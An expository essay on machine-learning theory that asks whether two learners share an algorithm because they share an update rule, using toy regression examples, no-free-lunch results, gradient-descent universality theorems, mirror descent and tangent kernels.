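# Whether learning algorithms are individuated by their update rules or by architecture and data

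## The parts of a learning algorithm and what it means for two to be the same

A learning algorithm is a procedure that takes data and returns a predictor, a function that gives answers for inputs the data did not contain. For example, it may use labelled photographs to produce a function that labels new ones, or a large body of text to produce a function that assigns a probability to each possible next word. In most current AI systems the predictor is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Some form of gradient descent sets these parameters, changing them in small steps that reduce an error. Chatbots, image generators and game-playing programs share this method, and Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, argues that one error-driven mechanism underlies a surprisingly wide range of them. Their network structures,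 training data and measures of error have much less in common. Whether they learn by the same algorithm depends on which parts of the procedure the word "algorithm" covers.

### The parts of a learner

*Machine Learning Basics*, a textbook chapter by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, describes a learning algorithm as a combination of a dataset, a model, a cost function and an optimisation algorithm. Imbue, an AI company that funds research on deep learning theory, gave nearly the same list (architecture, data, objective, learning rule) when it presented *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) by Simon, Kunin and colleagues. The initial parameter values and the budget, meaning how long training runs, also belong on the list because changing either can change the result.

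In symbols, the data are pairs of an input x and a correct answer y. The architecture is the fixed form of the function, f_θ(x), where θ stands for the whole list of parameters; it comes with starting values, usually random ones. The loss L(θ) is a single number that measures how badly f_θ does on the data. The update rule, or optimiser, turns the current loss into a change of the parameters. For gradient descent one step is

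θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ is the list of parameters after t steps. The gradient, ∇L(θₜ), is a list of the same length. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if the corresponding parameter alone increased slightly. Subtracting the gradient moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and the learning rate η, a small positive number, scales the move. Large systems use a stochastic version, which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random sample of examples, because using all the data each time would take too much computation.

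Neither the network nor the data appears in that formula by name. Both sit inside L. With n examples and squared error,

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ (f_θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

so a new architecture or a new dataset changes the function whose slope the rule follows, while the rule looks the same on the page. Kunin, in the interview that Imbue published alongside the paper, contrasts this with civil engineering. A bridge designer designs the bridge itself; a machine-learning engineer designs a set-up, and the model is whatever comes out of it.

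### One rule, two predictors

A small example shows how much the update rule leaves open. The data are two points, (−1, 1) and (1, 1). One learner fits a line, y = wx + b, starting from w = 0 and b = 0. Its loss is w² + (b − 1)². The derivative with respect to w is 2w, which starts at zero and stays there because the two points' contributions cancel. Only b changes, and with a learning rate of 0.1 it takes the values 0, 0.2, 0.36, 0.488 and so on towards 1. The finished predictor is the flat line y = 1, which predicts 1 at x = 2.

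Another learner uses the same rule, learning rate and data, but fits the curve y = wx², again starting from w = 0. Its loss is (w − 1)², and w takes the values 0, 0.2, 0.36, 0.488 and so on towards 1. These are the same values that b took in the line. The finished predictor is y = x², which predicts 4 at x = 2.

Both predictors fit the data perfectly. The parameter and the loss change identically in the two training runs, yet the predictions differ by a factor of four entirely because the parameter multiplies a different quantity in each. The predictions also depend on the number of training steps. After three steps, they are 0.488 and 1.952 at x = 2.

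### Learning algorithms as maps

A definition from learning theory settles this case. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, defines a learning algorithm as a function from a data set to an estimate of the target, the true relation between inputs and answers. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, likewise write A(S) for the classifier that algorithm A selects given the sample S. On this definition, two algorithms are the same when they return the same predictor for every possible sample. The line and the curve return different predictors from the same sample, so they are different algorithms, and the update rule is only one part of the algorithm.

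The definition also groups together procedures that an engineer would distinguish. Whenever the data contain at least two different inputs, exactly one line has the smallest squared error. Gradient descent with a small enough learning rate converges to that line, while a closed formula gives it in one calculation. If gradient descent runs until it converges, both procedures compute the same map, so the definition counts them as one algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that "learning functions" might be the better term, since many procedures, some far more efficient than others, can compute the same map.

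In practice, training uses random starting values and a random order of examples, so the same program returns a different network each time it runs. If two programs counted as the same algorithm only when they returned the same predictor, such a program would not count as the same algorithm as itself. A fair comparison therefore has to be between the probabilities with which each program returns each predictor.

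The definitions also treat data differently. The textbook recipe counts the dataset as a component of the algorithm, while the map definition treats it as the input. Under the map definition, a laboratory that trains one recipe on English and then on French has run one algorithm twice. The difference is a matter of terminology, but it can lead people who agree on the facts to disagree.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw a more useful distinction between data-only algorithms, which need only a training sample, and model-dependent ones, which also need a class of hypotheses. Their example of a model-dependent method is empirical risk minimisation, which chooses from the class a hypothesis that makes the fewest errors on the sample. As Sterkenburg explains in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), fixing the class turns the generic method into a particular data-only algorithm, and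 a different class gives a different algorithm. "Gradient descent" also names a generic method. It becomes a map from data to predictors only after someone has chosen an architecture, starting values, a loss and a budget. It can therefore be correct to say both that two systems use the same generic method and that they are different data-only algorithms.

The map from dataset to predictor can also include steps outside the training code. Wolpert imagines a scientist who tests a fixed set of algorithms on held-out portions of the data (cross-validation) and trains the best one on the full set. This routine takes a dataset and returns a predictor, so it is itself a learning algorithm. By the same reasoning, a company that tries twenty network designs and keeps the best is running a learning algorithm that includes the search.

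### Why every learner needs a bias

The two points give no reason to prefer 1 or 4 at x = 2. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it return one of these answers. In 1980, Mitchell gave the standard definition of a bias as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another apart from strict consistency with the examples. Gordon and desJardins quote this definition in their 1995 survey and divide biases into representational ones, which fix the hypotheses a learner can express, and procedural ones, which govern how it searches among them.

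The toy learners have both representational and procedural biases. The curve y = wx² cannot express a flat line at height 1, and the line y = wx + b cannot express a parabola. These representational limits come from the architecture. A procedural bias appears when we remove the point (−1, 1) and fit the line to (1, 1) alone, because infinitely many lines then fit. Gradient descent starting from w = b = 0 changes w and b by equal amounts, stops at w = b = ½ and predicts 1.5 at x = 2. If it starts from w = 1 and b = 0, where the loss is already zero, it never moves and predicts 2.

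The no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s, rule out a better algorithm that has no bias and simply follows the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give an example in which somebody guesses on each of three mornings, from the record of earlier mornings alone, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible three-day histories. A rule must give a guess for each of the seven records it might face (one empty, two of a single day, four of two days), so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible rules. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. Averaged over the eight histories, every rule is therefore wrong half the time, whether it sensibly expects more of the same or always expects the opposite.

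Wolpert's theorem generalises the example. Under common conditions on how errors are scored, any two learning algorithms have the same error on inputs outside the training set, averaged over all possible targets with equal weight. Wolpert points out that a scientist who picks the algorithm with the worst cross-validation score therefore does as well on this average as one who picks the best.

This result depends largely on the equal weighting. If every target is equally likely, the label of an unseen case is a coin toss no matter how many cases one has seen, so the average describes a world in which nobody can learn anything. Rao and colleagues made this criticism in 1995. Sterkenburg and Grünwald endorse it and add that the burden of defending the uniform weighting lies with Wolpert. Wolpert replies that he uses the uniform distribution in the theorems only as a tool and does not advocate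 it. He argues that observing that the real world is not uniform is not enough to determine which algorithm to use in it.

The part of the result that matters for comparing learners does not depend on averaging. Sterkenburg and Grünwald state that for any data-only algorithm, there is a situation in which it does badly while some other data-only algorithm does well. With the toy learners, for example, if the truth is y = 1 everywhere, the line is exactly right at x = 2 and the curve is off by 3. If the truth is y = x², the curve is exactly right there and the line is off by 3. How well a learner does depends on the fit between its bias and the problems it meets. A name that leaves out the bias, as "gradient descent" largely does, is therefore not enough to predict how well a system will learn.

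### Sameness depends on the purpose

Computer scientists had already met this difficulty with ordinary algorithms. Yanofsky describes two extremes in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*. At one, every program is its own algorithm. At the other, any two programs that perform the same operation are the same algorithm, which would make quicksort and mergesort identical even though they sort a list in quite different ways. Most people want a criterion between these extremes, but Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that there is no precise criterion of that kind that suits all purposes.

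Their central example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger. Modern textbooks divide and keep the remainder, which replaces many subtractions with one step. The subtraction version is slower, but a child who cannot yet divide can carry it out. Nearly every mathematician calls both "the Euclidean algorithm" despite these differences. The shared idea is what matters for writing a proof, but a programmer with a slow processor has reason to care about the difference in speed.

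A series of small changes can also turn one algorithm into another, even if no single change seems to. Blass and colleagues describe how Blass puts exam papers in alphabetical order. He splits the pile into small stacks, sorts each by inspection, then merges them. This is mergesort if each stack holds one paper, and insertion sort, which everyone regards as a different algorithm, if the whole pile is a single stack. Varying the stack size gives a chain of procedures between the two, and hardly anyone would call neighbours in the chain different algorithms. Learners form such chains as well. Suppose a learner fits y = w|x|ᵖ to the two points of the earlier example, so that its prediction at x = 2 is 2ᵖ. The prediction is 1 at p = 0, which matches the line, and 4 at p = 2, which matches the curve. Raising p by 0.01 changes the prediction by about 0.7 per cent, and no such step seems to turn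 one learner into another.

Blass and colleagues conclude that any worthwhile notion of sameness will suit some fairly specific purpose, and that different purposes will yield different notions. On this view, precise comparisons are still possible if whoever makes one first states its purpose.

In *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr (1982) distinguished three levels at which one can understand a device that processes information, and explained them with a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the device does and why. The register adds because the rules shoppers expect (the order of the goods must not matter, buying nothing must cost nothing) define addition. The algorithmic level covers how the device does this, including which numerals it uses and which procedure it follows, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. The implementation level covers the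 physical machinery. A child with a pencil may follow the register's algorithm with different hardware, and a register that worked in binary would do the same computation by another algorithm.

Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, applied the computational, algorithmic and implementation levels to DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games. They place the goal of earning reward at the computational level and Q-learning, a method of estimating how much reward each action will eventually bring, at the algorithmic level. The network architecture and the optimiser both fall under implementation. On this analysis, two game-playing programs with different optimisers can run the same algorithm. But when Hamrick and Mohamed analyse the program's visual network separately, they place its architecture at the algorithmic level and the computer chips at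 the implementation level. They invite readers to disagree with these placements, since one aim of the exercise is to expose hidden assumptions.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that one can also apply Marr's levels to either the learning process or the finished network. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, proposed adding learning as a level above Marr's three. Nishihara, in a remark printed with that proposal, preferred to give learning its own three levels: a mathematics of learning, particular learning algorithms, and the mechanisms that carry them out. Nishihara's version is more useful here because it separates the procedure that trains a network from the procedure the trained network follows.

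The choice of level of analysis can determine whether two learning algorithms count as the same before any evidence is considered. Rothschild deliberately works at the computational level, where differences between network designs don't matter. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) shows that this level can explain a model's behaviour. GPT-4, an older chatbot model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17 per cent of the time when it was 29. The likely reason is that 30 appears more often in written text, which the model was trained to predict. This explanation uses the loss and the data but not the update rule.

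### Four tests

Comparisons between learners mostly serve one of a few purposes, and each purpose calls for its own test of sameness.

| Test | What has to match | Who needs it | The line and the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | The update formula | A programmer reusing training code | Same |
| Map | The predictor returned for every dataset | A researcher replacing one procedure with another | Different |
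| Results | Scores on a stated task, within a stated margin | A buyer choosing between systems | Same on the two data points, different at x = 2 |
| Growth | How performance changes as data, model size and computation increase | A forecaster of future capability | Different |

Learners that pass the map test get the same results on every task because they return the same predictors, but the computing resources they use can grow at different rates. Blass and colleagues describe two ways of feeding one program's output into another, one that stores the intermediate text and one that recomputes each character when needed. The outputs are identical, but the running time can grow in proportion to the input's length when the text is stored and with the square of that length when it is recomputed. Two learners can pass the formula test without being the same in any of these other ways, as the line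 and the curve showed.

The results test is the easiest to run, but it is easy to read too much into, because equal scores under ordinary conditions don't show that two algorithms are the same. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or denied information they rely on. Evidence from human perception, much of it from such conditions, persuaded Marr and Poggio that the brain does not use their first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes, although the theory of what the brain had to compute stayed the same.

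Two models can also score equally on one amount of data but differ on more. The line and the curve both fit two points with no error. Suppose the truth is y = x² and the number of points grows, spread evenly between −1 and 1. The curve's average squared error stays at zero. The line approaches y = 1/3, with an average squared error of about 0.09 that more data or training cannot reduce.

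## What a shared update rule does and does not determine

The line and the curve learned by the same update rule but ended at different predictors. One mathematical result shows that stochastic gradient descent, given the right network and starting weights, can reproduce any efficient learning procedure. Another shows that changing how a function depends on its parameters can have exactly the same effect as changing the update rule, so the boundary between optimiser and architecture depends partly on how we describe the system.

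### Any efficient learner inside a network

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved the universality result for inputs that are strings of n bits and answers that are yes or no. Suppose a learning procedure reaches a certain accuracy and is efficient by computer scientists' standard, meaning that its running time and number of examples are polynomial (they grow no faster than a fixed power of n). Then there is a network of polynomial size, with particular starting weights, that reaches almost the same accuracy when stochastic gradient descent trains it on one example at a time for a polynomial number of steps. The difference in accuracy vanishes as n grows. The starting weights may depend on the procedure but not on the function to be learned. If they could depend on that function, the theorem would be trivial, because one could store the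 function in the network before training.

The construction turns the network into a computer that uses some of its weights as memory. Each unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. Abbe and Sandon choose a function that outputs 2 for every sum above 1.5 and −2 for every sum below −1.5. In these flat ranges, a small change in an incoming weight has no effect on the output, so the gradient for that weight is zero and gradient descent does not change it.

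Any digital circuit can be built from units that always operate on the flat parts of their activation function, where the gradient is zero. For example, if 2 stands for true and −2 for false, a unit can compute "A and B" by adding the two inputs and subtracting 2. The sum is 2 if both are true and −2 or −6 otherwise. A network can therefore contain a program that runs during training but is never changed by it.

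Memory requires weights that change only when the program triggers a change. Each bit is stored as the sign of one weight, and the paths from that weight to the network's output run through units that the program can push onto a flat part of their activation function. The weight stays fixed while the units are there. When the program releases one of these units and the network's output is wrong, the gradient step flips the weight's sign without changing its magnitude, because Abbe and Sandon chose the learning rate to make the step the right size.

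If the network answers correctly, the loss is at its minimum and every gradient is zero, so the update can't store the example in memory. During the learning phase, the network therefore outputs the opposite of a random guess. This output is wrong half the time, which allows the update to store the example. Because this chance is one half for every example, the stored examples are a fair sample, and the emulation needs only about twice as many examples as the original procedure. Once the memory holds enough examples, the network stops storing them and gives its best answer.

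Abbe and Sandon illustrate this with parity, a standard hard case for neural networks. Somebody secretly picks a set of positions in a bit string, and the label is 1 if an odd number of those positions hold a 1. Adding bit strings position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0, adds their labels in the same way, so a learner can work out new labels from known ones. Suppose three examples show that 110, 011 and 001 all have the label 1. The three strings add up to 100, so its label is 1 + 1 + 1 = 1. The secret positions in this case are the first and the third. With n independent examples of n-bit strings, a learner can work out the label of every string. The emulating network sets aside n(n + 1) bits of memory for these examples and a few more for a counter, and fills the example memory after seeing about 2n examples.

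Gradient descent contributes very little here, since it only flips the signs of stored weights, and the program controls when. The starting weights contained the method for solving parity before any data arrived. A learner with different starting weights would use a different method, such as looking up the most similar stored example, under the same update formula. All these learners count as one algorithm under the formula test from the last section, but as different algorithms under the map test.

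### Batch size and precision

Abbe and Sandon also proved that gradient descent cannot learn parities if it uses the average gradient over all possible inputs, instead of one example at a time, and a little random noise disturbs each step. For large n, a polynomial-size network trained this way will not beat guessing by any useful margin, whatever its architecture and starting weights, even with 2^(n/10) steps and noise of variance as small as 2^(−n/10).

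An averaged gradient reveals little about which parity produced the labels, because each of its entries measures, in effect, how well some quantity computed by the network correlates with them. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. If a quantity is scaled so that its average square is 1, its squared correlations with all 2ⁿ parities therefore add up to at most 1. A typical correlation is then at most about 2^(−n/2), or roughly 10⁻¹⁵ for n = 100. Even tiny amounts of noise hide a correlation that small, whereas single examples keep the information that averaging destroys.

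Learning theorists had studied the same weakness in the statistical query model, which Kearns introduced in the 1990s. A learner in this model can request only the average of some quantity over the whole population, and it receives an answer that is correct to within a set tolerance. It never sees individual examples. Efficient learners of this kind cannot learn parities, which are easy to learn from examples.

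Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that the power of stochastic gradient descent depends on how finely the computer records each gradient compared with how many examples it averages, rather than on randomness alone. Let b be the batch size, the number of examples per step, and let ρ be the rounding unit. The computer stores each gradient entry, which lies between −1 and 1, as a multiple of ρ.

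- If bρ is below 1/8, gradient descent on a suitable network can match any method that learns from examples.
- If bρ² exceeds a constant times a logarithmic term, which depends on the number of steps and parameters, gradient descent can do no more than a statistical-query learner.
- At every setting of b, with ρ chosen to suit the tolerance, it can do at least as much as a statistical-query learner.

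In a batch of b examples, each contributes 1/b to the average. When the rounding is finer than 1/b, the average still contains some information about individual examples. When the rounding is coarser than the random variation between batches, which is about 1/√b, a batch average is indistinguishable from the population average. For batches of 1,000, the first case begins at a rounding unit of 1/8,000, or 13 bits per entry, and the second begins somewhere above 0.03. Nobody has settled what happens between these two thresholds.

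Abbe, Kamath and colleagues show that fine averages are enough by giving a method for recovering a single example from them. The method estimates the fraction of examples in a fresh batch of size b that begin with a certain string of bits. This fraction is a multiple of 1/b, so rounding a sufficiently precise estimate gives the exact count. If several examples match, the method extends the string by a 0 or a 1, with probabilities proportional to the number of matching examples that have each bit next, and repeats the estimate on a new batch. If exactly one matches, the remaining averages give the rest of its bits. Repeating the process yields as many examples as a learner needs.

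Full-batch training, which uses the same m examples at every step, is also universal if the rounding unit is below 1/(8m). For a million examples, this requires only 23 bits. So the contrast that Abbe and Sandon found between stochastic and full gradients depends on precision.

These limits are an important exception to the update rule's general lack of influence. They hold for every network and every set of starting weights, so a gradient method with large batches and coarse rounding restricts what its users can learn. But the restriction comes from batch size and rounding precision, which do not appear in the update formula, so two engineers who both report using gradient descent could be using methods that differ in what they can learn.

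### Ordinary starting weights

Universality does not explain why deep learning works. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues say they do not think modern deep learning behaves like their constructions, which need a carefully built network and an extremely particular initialisation. The theorem also does not show that a single network can learn everything, which no efficient learner can do under standard cryptographic assumptions.

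Training from the usual random starting weights removes much of the freedom. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, analyse such training through its symmetries. In a fully connected network, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. If the starting weights come from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, flipping the sign of, say, the third input in every training and test example does not change how well the network learns, because each starting weight was as likely to be positive as negative. If a learner with this symmetry can learn one function, it can also learn every sign-flipped version of it, so when that larger family is too hard to learn, the original function is too.

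Abbe and Boix-Adserà apply the argument to a task whose inputs are all +1 or −1 and whose answer is their sum modulo 8, with some noise added. If a certain cryptographic problem is as hard as most experts believe, stochastic gradient descent on this kind of network cannot learn the task in polynomial time. A network that already computed the sum at initialisation would not need to learn it. They note that the symmetry that makes the task hard depends on the optimiser, the architecture and the initialisation together.

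Changing only the distribution of the random starting weights can determine whether training succeeds in polynomial time. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) studied the full parity, in which the inputs are +1 or −1 and the label is the product of all of them, so there is no secret set to find. They kept the update rule and the two-layer network fixed. When each first-layer weight started at +1 or −1 with equal chance, training reached perfect accuracy in a polynomial number of steps, and under one choice of loss a single full-gradient step was enough. With Gaussian starting weights, the same algorithm needs exponential time.

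If every weight is ±1, the weighted sum of d inputs is d minus twice the number of places where weight and input have opposite signs. Whether that number is odd or even determines the product of the inputs, up to a sign that is fixed for each unit. So every hidden unit's weighted sum already determines this product, and training only has to extract it. Gaussian weights destroy this pattern. But Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues prove that learning still succeeds when the ±1 starting weights are perturbed by Gaussian noise of size up to about 1/d.

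### One data point and two parameterisations

Parameterisation provides a less contrived example of how little the update rule determines. Suppose a linear model with two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, is fitted to a single data point with x = (1, 2) and y = 2. Every pair of weights on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 2 fits the point perfectly, so the learner's bias must determine which pair it learns.

The gradient of the squared error is always a multiple of the input (1, 2). Gradient descent from (0, 0) therefore moves along that direction until it meets the line of solutions at (0.4, 0.8), the solution closest to the starting point.

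Now write each weight as a square, w = u², and run gradient descent on u. The model can still express every solution with non-negative weights. In the limit of very small steps, which mathematicians call gradient flow, u moves at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss with respect to u. With L′(w) for the slope with respect to w, the chain rule gives

du/dt = −2u L′(w)

dw/dt = 2u · du/dt = −4u² L′(w) = −4w L′(w)

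Plain gradient flow on w would give dw/dt = −L′(w). Squaring the parameter multiplies each weight's speed by four times its current size, so large weights move quickly and small ones slowly. Anyone who recorded only w would conclude that the learner used a different update rule.

The new rule leads to a different solution. Dividing both sides by w shows that ln w changes at a rate of −4L′(w) for each weight, and L′(w) is proportional to that weight's input. The second input is twice the first, so ln w₂ grows twice as much as ln w₁. If both weights start at 0.0001, then w₁ = 0.0001z and w₂ = 0.0001z², where z grows during training. Training ends when z + 2z² = 20,000, which gives z ≈ 99.75 and weights of about (0.01, 0.995). For the new input (1, 0), the plain learner predicts 0.4 and the squared learner predicts about 0.01.

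The starting value also affects where the learner finishes. If both weights start at 0.1, the squared learner finishes at about (0.29, 0.85). If they start at exactly zero, they never move, because the speed is proportional to w. *On exploration of an interior mirror descent flow for stochastic nonconvex constrained problem* (2025) analyses such false resting points, where the learner stops although the loss still has a slope, and shows that they occur in both the squared parameterisation and the corresponding rule on w.

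### When a parameterisation amounts to an update rule

The rule dw/dt = −4w L′(w) belongs to a family called mirror descent, which Nemirovski and Yudin introduced long before deep learning. A user of mirror descent picks a strictly convex function R, one that curves upwards in every direction, and applies the gradient step to the slope of R instead of to the weights:

∇R(wₜ₊₁) = ∇R(wₜ) − η ∇L(wₜ)

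With R(w) = ½‖w‖², half the squared length of w, the slope of R is w itself and the formula is ordinary gradient descent. In general, very small steps give

dw/dt = −[∇²R(w)]⁻¹ ∇L(w)

where ∇²R is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply R curves. Weights move slowly where R curves sharply. For w = u² the multiplier has to be 4w, so the second derivative of R is 1/(4w), and R(w) = ¼ Σ w(ln w − 1), a form of entropy.

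Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, established when this translation is possible. Let w = G(u) for some smooth map G. They prove that gradient flow on u moves w exactly as a mirror flow does, with a single function R, under these main conditions:

- Training takes place in continuous time, with infinitely small steps.
- The parameterisation is regular, meaning that from any point some small change in u can move w in any direction.
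- The parameterisation commutes. If one follows the slope of one coordinate of G for a while and then the slope of another, the result is the same as in the opposite order.

A map in which each weight has its own parameters, such as w = u² away from zero, always commutes, because changing one weight's parameters does not affect the other weights. The function R depends on the parameterisation and the starting point but not on the loss. The result can therefore be called an update rule, since one formula on w reproduces the squared learner on every dataset.

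The theorem also shows that if a linear model converges to a perfect fit, it reaches the one with the smallest R. For squared weights that start at a tiny common value, R depends mostly on the sum of the weights. In the example, that sum is 1 for (0, 1), 1.2 for the plain learner's (0.4, 0.8), and 2 for (2, 0). This is why the squared learner puts nearly everything on the second weight.

Conversely, Li and colleagues prove that every mirror flow with a smooth R is gradient flow under some commuting parameterisation. The proof uses Nash's embedding theorem, which states that any curved space fits into a flat space of high enough dimension without distorting lengths. Gradient flow in the flat space then reproduces the mirror flow in the curved one. The proof shows that the parameterisation exists but does not give a practical way to construct it.

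The converse covers only mirror flows, which depend on the present weights and the present gradient. Optimisers such as Adam also keep running averages of earlier gradients, so the theorem does not show that every optimiser is equivalent to gradient descent. Among mirror flows, however, saying that two learners both use gradient flow does not restrict how their predictors' weights move, because a suitable parameterisation can produce any mirror flow.

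### One change under three descriptions

The worked example allows an even simpler translation, which does not require taking the limit of small steps. If the unit of the first input changes from centimetres to millimetres, the data point for the same object becomes (10, 2). Gradient descent from zero then moves along (10, 2) and stops at about (0.192, 0.038). In the original units, where the first weight multiplies centimetres, this is about (1.92, 0.04). The learner now relies almost entirely on the first input, whereas before the change it relied mostly on the second.

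Building a fixed multiplier of 10 into the network would produce the same result without changing the data. So would multiplying every step of w₁ by 100, which changes neither the data nor the network. This is an example of preconditioning, multiplying the gradient by a fixed matrix before taking the step.

| Part that changes | The change | Final weights in original units |
|---|---|---|
| Data | First input multiplied by 10 | (1.92, 0.04) |
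| Architecture | f(x) = 10v₁x₁ + v₂x₂, with training on v | (1.92, 0.04) |
| Optimiser | Each step of w₁ multiplied by 100 | (1.92, 0.04) |

The factor is 100 because the multiplier acts twice. It makes the loss ten times as sensitive to v₁, and each change in v₁ then produces a change ten times as large in w₁. More generally, if w = Av for a fixed matrix A, a gradient step on v changes w by −η AAᵀ ∇L(w), which is a gradient step on w with the preconditioner AAᵀ. This equivalence is exact at every step and at any learning rate.

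The three descriptions therefore name one map from data to predictor, and the predictions cannot settle whether the new behaviour comes from the data, the architecture or the optimiser. This is a problem for individuating learners by their update rules, because "the same update rule" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the parameters to which the rule applies. Gradient descent on v and preconditioned descent on w have different formulas but are the same learner. Individuating by architecture alone also fails, since the engineer's network differs from the programmer's. The combination of data, architecture and optimiser stays the same under all these redescriptions.

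The division into parts is still useful. In actual code, the parameters are already fixed, so replacing one optimiser with another is a well-defined change. The result applies to the optimiser in that network with those starting weights. Attributing it to the optimiser in general requires further evidence.

### Finite steps and nonlinear networks

Real training uses finite steps, which break the exact match for curved parameterisations. One step of gradient descent on u changes w to w(1 − 2ηL′)², while the corresponding mirror descent step changes it to w·exp(−4ηL′). The two agree closely only when ηL′ is small. In the worked example with a learning rate of 0.025, gradient descent on u takes about twenty steps and ends near (0.014, 0.993). Mirror descent still ends at (0.010, 0.995), because its steps preserve the two-to-one ratio between the logarithms. The gap is modest here, but w₁ is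 about 40 per cent larger under gradient descent.

Parameters that multiply each other bring another complication, and nearly all networks have them. Let a single weight be a product, w = ab. Gradient flow on a and b gives

dw/dt = −(a² + b²) L′(w)

The speed depends on a and b separately, and w does not determine them. The pairs (1, 0) and (10, 0) both give w = 0 and so compute the same function, but the second starts learning a hundred times as fast. The pair (0, 0) also computes that function but never learns. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant at its starting value, c. The speed factor therefore equals √(c² + 4w²), and the formula becomes an update rule for w that depends on the starting values of a and b through c.

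With more weights, even this repair can fail. Li and colleagues prove that the factorisation W = UUᵀ, which writes a matrix as the product of a smaller matrix and its transpose, does not in general correspond to any mirror flow. The commuting condition does not hold because the order of small movements matters. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (2026) extends the framework from gradient descent to other steepest-descent rules, but finds that the extension does not cover some linear models in which each weight is a product of many parameters.

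A learner that does not fit the standard form can still behave much like one that does. Vega, Molinari and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization by Reparametrization*, study a linear network with two fully connected layers. Its overall weights are β = Ww, where W is the matrix of first-layer parameters and w is the vector of second-layer parameters. No mirror flow matches its training in ordinary time. If the two layers start in balance, however, the overall weights follow the path of a mirror flow at a speed proportional to the square root of the length of β. Vega and colleagues prove that training converges and show which solution it reaches. For the single data point, a balanced start with both overall weights at 0.0001 leads to about (0.40, 0.80), which is almost the plain learner's answer. The extra layer changes the speed of learning considerably but has little effect on the final predictor.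 Under the map test, the two learners are therefore close if training runs to the end, but stopping early can separate them.

In some large networks, different update rules produce the same result. Liang and Montúfar (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow for Shallow Neural Networks in Univariate Regression*, show that gradient flow and a broad class of mirror flows reach the same final function in networks with one hidden layer as the width goes to infinity. Each parameter moves so little that the curvature of the potential R around it stays nearly constant, and a constant curvature only rescales time. But when R becomes more sharply curved as the network widens, the choice of R affects how strongly the learner avoids bends of different sizes in the fitted function. Whether two optimisers count as the same learner can therefore depend on how their settings change with network size.

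Their analysis also contains a formula that shows, for nonlinear networks, why credit is hard to divide. Let f be the list of the network's predictions on the training inputs and y the correct answers. Let J be the table of sensitivities, which records how much each prediction changes with each parameter, and let P = [∇²R]⁻¹ be the optimiser's multiplier. Under squared error the predictions change according to

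df/dt = −η J P Jᵀ (f − y)

The architecture enters through J and the optimiser through P, but only the product J P Jᵀ affects the training predictions at that moment. In the rescaling example, this product is 104 whether the factor of 10 is in the data, the network or the optimiser. In a linear model J never changes, so the ambiguity lasts throughout training. In a nonlinear network J changes as the parameters move, so two learners that agree at one moment can diverge later. No known theorem translates the common optimisers for large networks into changes of architecture across a full training run of finite, noisy steps.

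Replacing gradient descent with another procedure can also help measure what it adds. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) compare it with guess and check, which draws random weights until a set fits the training data. If this worked as well, the architecture and the distribution of random weights would account for most of the ability to generalise. For matrix factorisation, a common test case in neural network theory, they prove that guess and check generalises worse as the network gets wider, and that it does worse than gradient descent on wide networks. Guess and check generalises better as the network gets deeper. How much the update rule contributes to generalisation therefore depends on the network's width and depth.

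## How architecture changes what gradient descent learns

Under plain gradient descent, the optimiser's multiplier P has no effect in the formula for the training predictions, leaving only the sensitivities that the architecture supplies. The same formula extends to inputs outside the training set and shows how one update rule can generalise differently in different networks.

### How an error at one input changes the prediction at another

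Suppose training follows gradient flow on half the sum of squared errors, which for two data points equals the mean squared error used before. The parameters then move according to

dθ/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)

where ∇f(xᵢ) lists how strongly each parameter affects the prediction at xᵢ. The prediction at any other input x changes only because the parameters change, so the chain rule gives

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

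K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The function K is called the tangent kernel. If the same parameters raise the predictions at x and xᵢ, K is positive, and correcting an error at xᵢ also moves the prediction at x. If K is zero, correcting the error does not change the prediction at x.

For the line y = wx + b, the sensitivities to w and b are x and 1, so K = xx′ + 1. For the curve y = wx², the only sensitivity is x², so K = x²x′². Both models start at zero and are too low by 1 at each of the two training points, so each prediction's initial speed is the sum of two kernel values.

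| Prediction | Line: K with −1, K with 1 | Line: speed | Curve: K with −1, K with 1 | Curve: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At x = 1 | 0, 2 | 2 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| At x = 2 | −1, 3 | 2 | 4, 4 | 8 |

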